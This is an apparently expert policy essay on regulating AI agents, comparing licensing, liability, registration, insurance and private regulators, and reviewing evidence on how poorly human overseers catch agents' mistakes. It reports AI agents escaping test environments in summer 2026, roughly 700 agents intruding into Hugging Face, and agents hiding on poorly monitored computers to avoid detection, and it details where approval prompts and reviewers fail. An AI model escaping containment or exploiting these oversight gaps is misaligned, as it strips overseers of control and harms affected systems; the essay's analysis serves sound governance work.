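An agent is useful mainly because it saves time. Suppose the grocer needs 20 minutes to order coffee by hand and the agent needs 40 steps. If the grocer has to approve every step and each approval takes 30 seconds, the agent saves no time. If the grocer is serving customers and takes ten minutes to notice each request, the order takes almost seven hours.

Large numbers of simple transactions cause the same problem. A company whose agents handle 10,000 refunds a day would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts to review each one for a minute. It would probably stop using the agents or have the reviewers spend less time on each refund.

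Hardly anyone proposes requiring human approval of every step, and these numbers are a decisive argument against it. If the grocer spent one minute approving only the payment, the agent would still save 19 minutes. California's vetoed SB 903 came closer to what the critics object to, because it would have required a professional to approve routine screening results.

The International Center for Law & Economics objects more generally to rules that assume a human operator. Its best example is a petition General Motors filed in January 2018, seeking exemptions from federal vehicle standards for a self-driving car. The road safety agency took 15 months to ask for public comments, and GM withdrew the petition in 2020 before the agency made a final decision. The center wants regulators to set standards for results instead. For agents, a rule might limit duplicates to one order in 1,000 and let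 the company decide whether a person or another program does the checking.

That is clearly better for duplicate orders, which anyone can count. It works badly for tasks with no single correct answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, and it doesn't help people who want a human to answer for the decision.

### Who writes the rules

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, called a license "an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment" in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024).

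The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. According to Wheeler, a license kept competitors out and made its holder rich, and the holder used that wealth to gain political influence. Broadcasters originally accepted duties to promote a diversity of voices, competition and fairness. The government later weakened or dropped those duties at the industry's urging, but the broadcasters kept their licenses. Wheeler expected the same to happen if Congress took up Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license the largest AI developers.

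A radio license has to exclude others because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, but an AI authority could license every company that passed its tests. Capture would then work more subtly, for example through tests that resemble what the biggest companies already do. A requirement for 50 full-time safety staff would cost OpenAI very little and put most startups out of business, whether or not it improved safety.

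Altman later told the Senate, in 2025, that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He would probably not have said so if a license simply benefited OpenAI. A large company may well prefer no license at all, and want to help design one only when it expects Congress to act.

Politicians can abuse a licensing system too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's current arrangement for reviewing models as de facto licensing. The administration had not made its framework public, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". An official who can refuse permission without giving reasons can punish a company for its politics, and companies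 that fear this will keep quiet.

This seems to be the critics' most serious objection to licensing, and exempting small firms doesn't answer it. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would help a good deal, both with licensing and with emergency powers, which carry the same danger.

### Business that goes elsewhere

Thierer warns that a confusing patchwork of state rules would handicap America in an "AI Cold War" with China. Supporters of open-weight models similarly argue that if American developers can't publish them without a license, people who want one will download a Chinese one. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) describes how policymakers have grown nervous about open models since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its author, Mark Dalton, thinks this fear is ceding ground to China. Hugging Face, which makes its money from hosting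 open models, asked the White House in March 2025 to support them and the research behind them. Its staff don't oppose every restriction, though, since Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues there argued against building fully autonomous agents.

Wheeler calls the likely result "pirate AI", after the unlicensed radio stations that the FCC tracks down. One such station consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Someone running an open-weight model at home would be harder to find than a pirate station, because there is no broadcast to trace.

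The competition argument is strongest when applied to developing models, because a research laboratory can move abroad or a foreign rival can overtake it. It is much weaker when applied to using agents. A grocery in Ohio that buys coffee through an agent can't move to Singapore to avoid the rules, and a state could require a license for any agent that prescribes drugs to its residents, wherever the model came from. Places with strict rules are more likely to lose products than employers. Meta, for example, announced in July 2024 that it would not release its new image-reading models in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules.

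China is also an odd example of lenient regulation. Since August 2023, its companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The rules are largely about censorship, and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public. Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models despite the requirement for prior approval, though nobody knows how they would have done without it.

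Taxes raise the same fear of lost business. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes the more basic objection that a tax on computing treats AI as a vice like smoking and raises the cost of every use of it, including medical research and translation. The strength of this objection depends on how much agents add to productivity.

### Resilience in place of prior permission

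Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose licensing advanced models, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a powerful technology that will spread at the speed of earlier ones. They think drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. Instead, they want governments to reduce uncertainty about the risks and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

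Their fullest argument against prior restriction is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written in 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law for models would have the first two features, and the administration's unpublished framework seems to have all three. A rule requiring grocers to approve large payments by their own agents would have only the first.

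Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing tends to lead to wider restrictions. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so licensing the leading developers would delay a dangerous ability only briefly. A government that wanted to keep the ability out of everyone's hands would have to restrict open-weight models next, and then paid access to capable models. It could end up deciding what researchers may publish. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear controls had. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of licensing to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

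Some critics of these measures would instead strengthen the targets of attack. Security experts would earn rewards for using AI to find and report weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers find them. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, which would hinder anyone trying to make a biological weapon, with or without AI. These critics point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and that anyone can download them, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. For ordinary agents, resilience would mean spending caps, backups and wholesalers' software that flags a second identical order. Jason Lemkin, for example, recovered his database because there was a way to restore it.

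Dalton comes close to this view in the R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026), which treats the summer 2026 escapes of AI agents as a cybersecurity problem and blames the "panic response" on descriptions that make the models sound human. Stronger barriers around test environments are the obvious remedy, but calling the problem cybersecurity doesn't settle who must build them, and Hugging Face had no say in how another company contained its agents.

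### Where they part from the free-market critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, at a pace set by human and organizational change. They criticize both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing professions and procedures from change. They object to bans on AI legal advice and to the resistance to self-driving cars, and Thierer would surely agree with them on this.

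Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Thierer about the role of government. Thierer mostly wants the federal government to stop states from interfering, and trusts markets and existing law to handle much else. Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, and accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. The resilience they favor also needs public money, new laws and agencies that work together. They differ most clearly on audits. Thierer wants Congress to stop states from requiring audits of AI systems for discrimination, while Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures on which people with opposite views of AI already agree. They also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, and export controls on chips a modest one.

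Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede a weakness in their case for resilience over licensing. Organizations change slowly, which gives workers and companies time to adapt to AI, but attackers can use it without reorganizing anything. Schools and hospitals, which also change slowly, would need their defenses ready before that happens. They admit that the federal government is bad at this sort of work and has so far done little of it. A country that rejects licensing in favor of resilience would have neither protection if it didn't pay for resilience.

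Resilience also puts no costs on AI companies, which its supporters count as an advantage. But if the hospital or the taxpayer pays for the hospital's new defenses, the companies whose products made attacks cheaper have no more reason than before to make those products safer. Resilience also can't undo some losses, such as a leak of medical records.

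## The case for liability, registration and insurance instead

Liability, unlike resilience, would put part of the cost of harm on the companies that sell or run agents. Its supporters would let anyone put an agent to work without asking permission, then make the people responsible for it pay for any harm. Registration would show who those people are, and compulsory insurance or a bond would make sure they could pay.

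Much of the appeal of liability is that harmless agents cost nothing to regulate. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 agents, licensing all of them would cost $2 billion and prevent $100 million in harm. If victims instead brought 100 claims of $1 million each, and each claim cost $300,000 in legal fees, the system would cost $30 million to run. An operator that suspected its agent was one of the 100 dangerous ones would spend $20,000 to avoid a $1 million claim. But an operator with no such suspicion would face an expected claim of only $1,000 and would do nothing, so liability prevents harm only when operators can foresee it.

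### The view that existing law is enough

Four British regulators have taken a position close to this one: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. On October 30, 2026, they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents through a shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them. According to *DRCF*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, all four had agreed in an earlier paper that existing UK law covers agents.

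The regulators don't want to wait for lawsuits, though. On November 16 they sent ministers a joint letter, which DRCF (2026) describes as setting out their expectations of companies that bring personal agents to market. In the letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), they complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Existing UK law also requires licenses for some activities, and applying it to agents keeps those requirements. For example, a company needs the FCA's authorization to give investment advice, whether a person or an agent delivers it.

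Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, adds that ministers have published no position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Mistakes in these services can be more serious than a wrong purchase, which a shopper can return, because someone whose agent fills in a benefits claim wrongly may lose the money they need for rent.

Courts have had little trouble with simple cases. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Contract law also covers software that makes deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form,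 two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits traditional legal principles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he wants targeted refinements of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, and thinks AI causes distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. An agent that finds security holes in widely used software might benefit third parties in this way. Its owner would pay for all its mistakes but collect only part of its value, and so might not run it. The exception for complex systems is broader than it sounds, because an agent usually combines a model from one company with scaffolding from another.

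Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration also wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. Some senators of both parties would go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

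### Where a lawsuit fails

Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security on December 2, 2026, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models. In the same journal, the law professor Gabriel Weil is more hopeful about what liability could do but also calls for changes in the law (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

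The coffee order shows why developers are hard to sue. Suppose the agent orders 600 bags when the grocer needed 60, and $3,000 worth goes stale. The grocer's contract with the agent provider probably limits what the provider owes, and the grocer has no contract with the model's developer. US courts generally don't let people sue a stranger for carelessness that cost them only money. Even if the agent had caused an injury, the victim would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

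The EU has closed part of this gap. Its new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove that the software was defective but not that anyone was careless. The directive protects individuals against injury, damage to their property and loss of their data, so it would not help the grocery with its coffee. A separate directive would have made it easier to prove carelessness in AI cases, but as AIhub notes, the EU has withdrawn it.

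Negligence law has another gap if agents remain risky however careful everyone is. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate in that case. Suppose a provider takes every sensible precaution and its agent still causes $50,000 in harm to a stranger once in 10,000 tasks. Strangers lose an average of $5 per task, and under negligence the provider owes them nothing. Strict liability would add the $5 to the price of each task, and people would stop using the agent for tasks worth only $3 to them.

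Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American tort law already has a suitable rule, the strict liability it applies to activities such as blasting. Courts usually ask whether the activity stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care and whether it is uncommon. Testing an agent that can break into computer systems might meet both conditions, but using an agent to order coffee would not. As agents become ordinary business tools, courts will also find it harder to call their use uncommon.

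Liability is harder to assign when agents deal with other agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this law assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. Defendants can still blame each other. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed a biology book on Amazon to more than $23 million. One program kept setting its price at 1.27 times the other's, and the other kept setting its price just below the first's. Neither rule would have done this alone. Nobody bought the book, but if an agent had, a court would have struggled to divide the loss. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before such cases arise.

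Liability works worst for disasters that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 million, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 million accident first. To make the company take the whole catastrophic risk into account, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the small accident. The logic is sound, but someone would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. No single liability rule covers all these cases, so ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on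 combining several.

### A license plate for agents

A victim can't sue anyone without knowing whose agent caused the harm. In August 2026 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu of the Center for AI Safety described a system of identifiers that would link each agent to a person or company. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare the identifier to a license plate, which means little by itself but lets someone look up the owner. For the grocer, it would work roughly like this:

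1. The grocer registers the agent with an independent registry, which records him as its principal.
2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two wholesalers can't combine their records to learn what the shop buys.
3. The grocer can add a profile that lists the model behind the agent, how it performed in tests, what it may do and who authorized it.
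4. When the agent places an order, the wholesaler decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm only that one exists, or ask for part of the profile, such as a spending limit.
5. If the agent causes harm, the wholesaler can use legal process to learn the grocer's name, which a neutral third party may hold until then.

Hadfield and colleagues would require more for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or ordering biological materials. They say the system needs no new law or government body and could start with technical standards that companies already use.

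A voluntary system probably won't be used much for ordinary purchases. If the wholesaler earns $58 on a $580 order and loses an average of 40 cents to duplicates, it will accept the order from an unidentified agent. Hadfield has also proposed a stricter rule, under which counterparties refuse unregistered agents. To enforce it, regulators could fine wholesalers that accept such orders, or courts could refuse to enforce the contracts. Making the contracts unenforceable would give wholesalers a strong reason to check that an agent is registered, though the law would also have to stop a dishonest grocer from keeping the coffee without paying.

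Kevin Werbach, who teaches law and business at the Wharton School, would combine three-tier registration with a surety bond. A surety is a company that promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount if an operator doesn't, and then recovers the money from the operator. A state could, for example, base the tiers on how much money an agent could commit. Agents that only read and draft might need just a name on file, and agents with a modest total spending limit might also need an identifier that counterparties can check. Only agents that could commit more than their operators could pay would need the bond.

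The US already requires something similar of freight brokers, who arrange shipping on other people's trucks. Each must register with the federal government and have a $75,000 bond or trust fund, so that truckers get paid if the broker fails. A fixed amount is easy to administer, but a broker can owe truckers far more than $75,000.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry of "trusted AI agents" as part of a larger legislative package (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). He published a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The bill is mainly a competition measure. It would require large online platforms to let customers use other companies' agents on the same terms as if the customers used the platform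 themselves.

The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Anyone who operates or offers an agent for use on such a platform would have to register with the FTC before the agent connected through the platform's special interface. This includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist who wrote his own shopping agent would have to register it and would then owe himself a duty of care. The grocer's agent would not need to register to buy from a coffee wholesaler, because no wholesaler has close to 50 million customers. An agent that edits live software inside a company would not need to register either.

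Registered agents would have duties much like those of a human broker or trustee, and no contract could waive them:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or profiling;
- not benefit at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request;
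- not pass the job to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

The record-keeping duty may be the most useful of these. A user whose agent bought the wrong television could see what the agent had read and done, which is the evidence the user would need for a negligence claim.

The draft allows platforms to turn away agents whose providers haven't registered but doesn't require them to, so it is much weaker than Hadfield's rule. The FTC could punish a provider that used the interface without registering, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, so a provider with 1,000 affected users could in theory owe about $53 million.

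A provider might avoid all this by having its agent control the customer's own web browser. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced doesn't address agents that use a platform "as" the customer. Such agents already exist. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser.

The bill also leaves open who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the agent's booking binds the user, or how the user, hotel, platform and provider should share the loss. Existing federal rules limit what consumers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank accounts, but generally not when the consumer gave someone the means to pay. It is unclear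 how that exception applies to software. The June draft leaves such questions to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake".

### When registration becomes a license

Warner's June draft falls somewhere between a registry and a license.

| | License | Pseudonymous identifiers | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
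| Can the agent start before anyone judges it? | No | Yes | Apparently yes, once its provider registers |
| What is closed to an unregistered agent? | The whole licensed activity | Counterparties that insist on an identifier | The special interfaces of large platforms |
| Who can withdraw it? | The authority | Whoever the registry's rules name | The FTC |

The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The agency or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Unlike a licensing rule, the draft does not require that evaluation to be finished before the agent can operate.

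After that, the difference shrinks, because the FTC could deregister a provider for violating its duties. The draft is unclear about how bad the violation must be, which would matter a great deal to a company with a million users. One provision covers any provider whose agent has broken a duty, while another attributes agents' violations to the provider when they form a pattern.

Losing registration hurts a provider only as much as it limits where the provider's agents can operate. Under the June draft, a deregistered provider could still sell agents that shop on small websites or work inside companies. If every bank, wholesaler and platform had to refuse unregistered agents, as Hadfield suggests, deregistration would shut the provider down, and registration would differ from a license only in that providers wouldn't have to wait for approval before starting. The term "registration" can be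 misleading. American stockbrokers "register" with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the commission must approve the registration or start proceedings to deny it within 45 days, and brokers normally can't do business without it.

Registration still lets companies start without waiting for approval, which protects small firms and unexpected uses. But it doesn't prevent political abuse, because an official who can remove a company from the register can threaten it as effectively as one who can refuse a license. The June draft lets providers appeal to the FTC when a platform shuts them out for security reasons, but leaves the deregistration procedure to rules the FTC would write later.

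### Operators too poor to pay

Registration does little for a victim if the operator has no money to pay damages. The operator in the earlier example had $100,000 and skipped a $2,000 precaution against a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 million in harm. If the law required $10 million in insurance, and the insurer added 30% to the expected harm of $10,000 to cover its own costs, the premium would be $13,000. An insurer that could verify the precaution would charge very little to operators that took it, so the operator would spend $2,000 to save nearly $13,000.

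If the insurer couldn't tell which operators had taken the precaution, it would have to charge them all the same premium. An operator would save nothing by being careful, and it would no longer risk its own $100,000, because the insurer would pay for any harm. Compulsory insurance would still compensate victims, but it could make accidents more frequent. Insurance therefore needs inspections almost as much as licensing does, though the insurer carries them out and loses money if it does so badly.

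A bond keeps the operator's money at risk, because the surety recovers what it pays from the operator. A surety therefore won't promise $10 million on behalf of a firm with $100,000 unless the firm puts up collateral. Bonds suit smaller, predictable sums, such as unpaid orders. If the grocer's agent could place 1,000 orders of $600 each, a bond for the full $600,000 would cost $12,000 a year at 2%. The grocer would probably cap the agent's total spending instead and need no bond, which would be a good result.

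Compulsory insurance would also help where owners put agents in separate companies, as in Avi-Yonah's tax proposal. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a kind of company that people would own and agents would run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They warn that people might use agents' legal personhood to escape liability.

### What an insurer needs to know

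An insurer bases its premium on the probability of a claim multiplied by the average claim size, and for agents it often knows neither. Suppose 1,000 similar agents run for a year without a claim. The insurer can be 95% confident that the annual risk per agent is below about 0.3%, but the true risk might be one in 100,000. If the average claim were $1 million, the fair premium would be anywhere from $10 to $3,000. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, and cars don't change overnight the way a model can. Mandatory incident reporting and identifiers that show which model was involved would help insurers set prices.

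Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, total claims will exceed $2 million about once in 600 years. If all the agents run on one model and fail for the same reason, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 1,000. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs hundreds of times as much capital. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a single provider's mistake.

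The insurance market in 2026 reflects both problems. In January, Verisk, which writes the standard policies that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted an exclusion for nearly any use of AI. A business's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its AI agent.

Specialists sell some of the missing cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy for losses from AI that performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, so the policy might not cover a system that performed poorly from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup founded to insure agents, audits them against its own safety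 standard and uses the results to price its policies. In 2026 a business can buy cover for an agent, but usually after an assessment and up to a limit far below what a catastrophe would cost.

If the law made insurance compulsory now, insurers would in effect decide which agents could run. They would probably accept a customer service agent with a good record and turn down a new kind of agent with no record, even a safe one. A sensible law might start with agents that can commit large sums, where losses are easy to count, and extend the requirement as insurers gain experience. Compulsory insurance rarely replaces licensing entirely. Drivers in most of the US need both, and so do operators of nuclear power plants.

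### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, proposed another role for private companies. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking agents, and could hire technical staff a government agency can't afford.

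This approach licenses the inspector instead of the agent, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does for the largest developers. Its main danger is that AI companies will choose whichever regulator is easiest to please. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for their ratings. Warner's June draft would bar the FTC from recognizing a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A body that earned all its revenue from 20 providers would still qualify, even though it would have reason to please them.

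The government can withdraw a lenient regulator's license, but only if it notices the leniency. For duplicate orders or wrong prescriptions, an agency could detect it by comparing accident rates every year. Comparing rates doesn't work for rare disasters, because a careless regulator and a careful one would both report zero accidents for years.

### Agents that copy themselves, split and merge

All of these systems depend on identifying which agent did what, even when agents copy themselves. Suppose the grocer's agent makes 20 copies of itself to question 20 wholesalers at once, and the copies then combine what they learned. If each copy inherits the $600 spending limit, together they could buy $12,000 worth of coffee. Hadfield and colleagues say an identification system must track an agent's family tree and what each version may do, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

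For liability, one identifier for the grocer would be enough, since he pays no matter which copy placed the order. To find and fix the fault, investigators would need to identify the copy and its model version. To stop a dangerous agent, the registry would have to block its principal's other copies too, or they would keep working. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to an investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine cites. Porcaro notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize the agents were its own. Identifiers might have helped it realize this sooner, but only if the agents had presented them to the systems they were breaking into.

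Criminals won't register their agents. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents with no principal might run on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. If banks demanded identification, such agents could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks and no simple way to reverse a payment. Extending banks' "know your customer" checks across the economy would be onerous and hard to enforce evenly. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers might instead train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorizes it. That could restrain a commercial agent that misbehaved, but a criminal with a copy of the model could remove the refusal with further training.

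Car registration has the same weakness, since bank robbers use stolen plates, but it still helps because police can see and stop a car that has no plate. A website can't easily detect an agent that clicks through pages in an ordinary browser, so a rule against unregistered agents can work only if websites can tell agents from people. The obvious method is to make people prove that they are human, but millions of shoppers would then have to identify themselves so that websites could detect a few agents.

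## Do human overseers catch agents' mistakes?

Human overseers are supposed to prevent agents from doing damage, whereas liability and insurance apply after the damage is done. Prevention requires enough people to check what agents do, and those people must notice when something is wrong. Most oversight rules assume that both conditions are met.

### Fifty reviewers for 100 agents

Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take 60 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an action, the company needs 50 people checking continuously to review all 6,000 actions each hour. If it reviews only the most consequential 2%, or 120 actions, one person can just about keep up.

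The saving depends on knowing which 2% to check. Deletions and large payments are easy to pick out, but it is much harder to spot a harmful action that looks routine, such as opening a file that happens to contain customers' passwords.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems had to reach 76% reliability with human help. Their unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second gave better warning of the cases it was likely to get wrong. The company with 100 agents would need about 20 reviewers at the first rate and 15 at the second. A law that made every company review the same share of actions would not account for this difference.

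### Automation bias before AI agents

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her conclusion that this is "an impossible task".

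Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS cites, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

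*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examined 41 policies. Of these, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. Green thought the stricter policies would fail too, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also thought such policies make officials feel safe adopting algorithms they should have rejected, and wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

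*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while people using the system got 69%. On bird photographs, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. People seem to need to be good at a task to know when to overrule an AI system.

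*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and finds a somewhat larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone, so this figure rests on a small part of the evidence. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

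A reviewer can make things worse by overruling correct decisions. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 cases right. A reviewer who catches half of the five mistakes but wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions fixes 2.5 cases and spoils 2.85. The better the agent, the more correct decisions there are to spoil. Wrong reversals matter a great deal for benefit claims or job applications, where a wrong refusal hurts someone, and much less for deletions, where it usually causes only a short delay.

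### Supervising agents in experiments

Most of those experiments gave people a single answer to accept or reject. An agent's overseer has to judge a series of actions, often while doing something else.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use it. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

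Fatigue explains only part of this. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and that fell to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low refusal rate. The rate in real work may therefore be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

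Ordinary consumers did much better in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. This slightly understates their vigilance, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

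The wording of the requests is a likely reason for the gap, though the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. A coding agent typically shows the command itself, which even a programmer may need time to understand.

Finished work can be as hard to judge as a command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks the programmers could run, but the researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns very little by asking its overseers whether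 they are sure.

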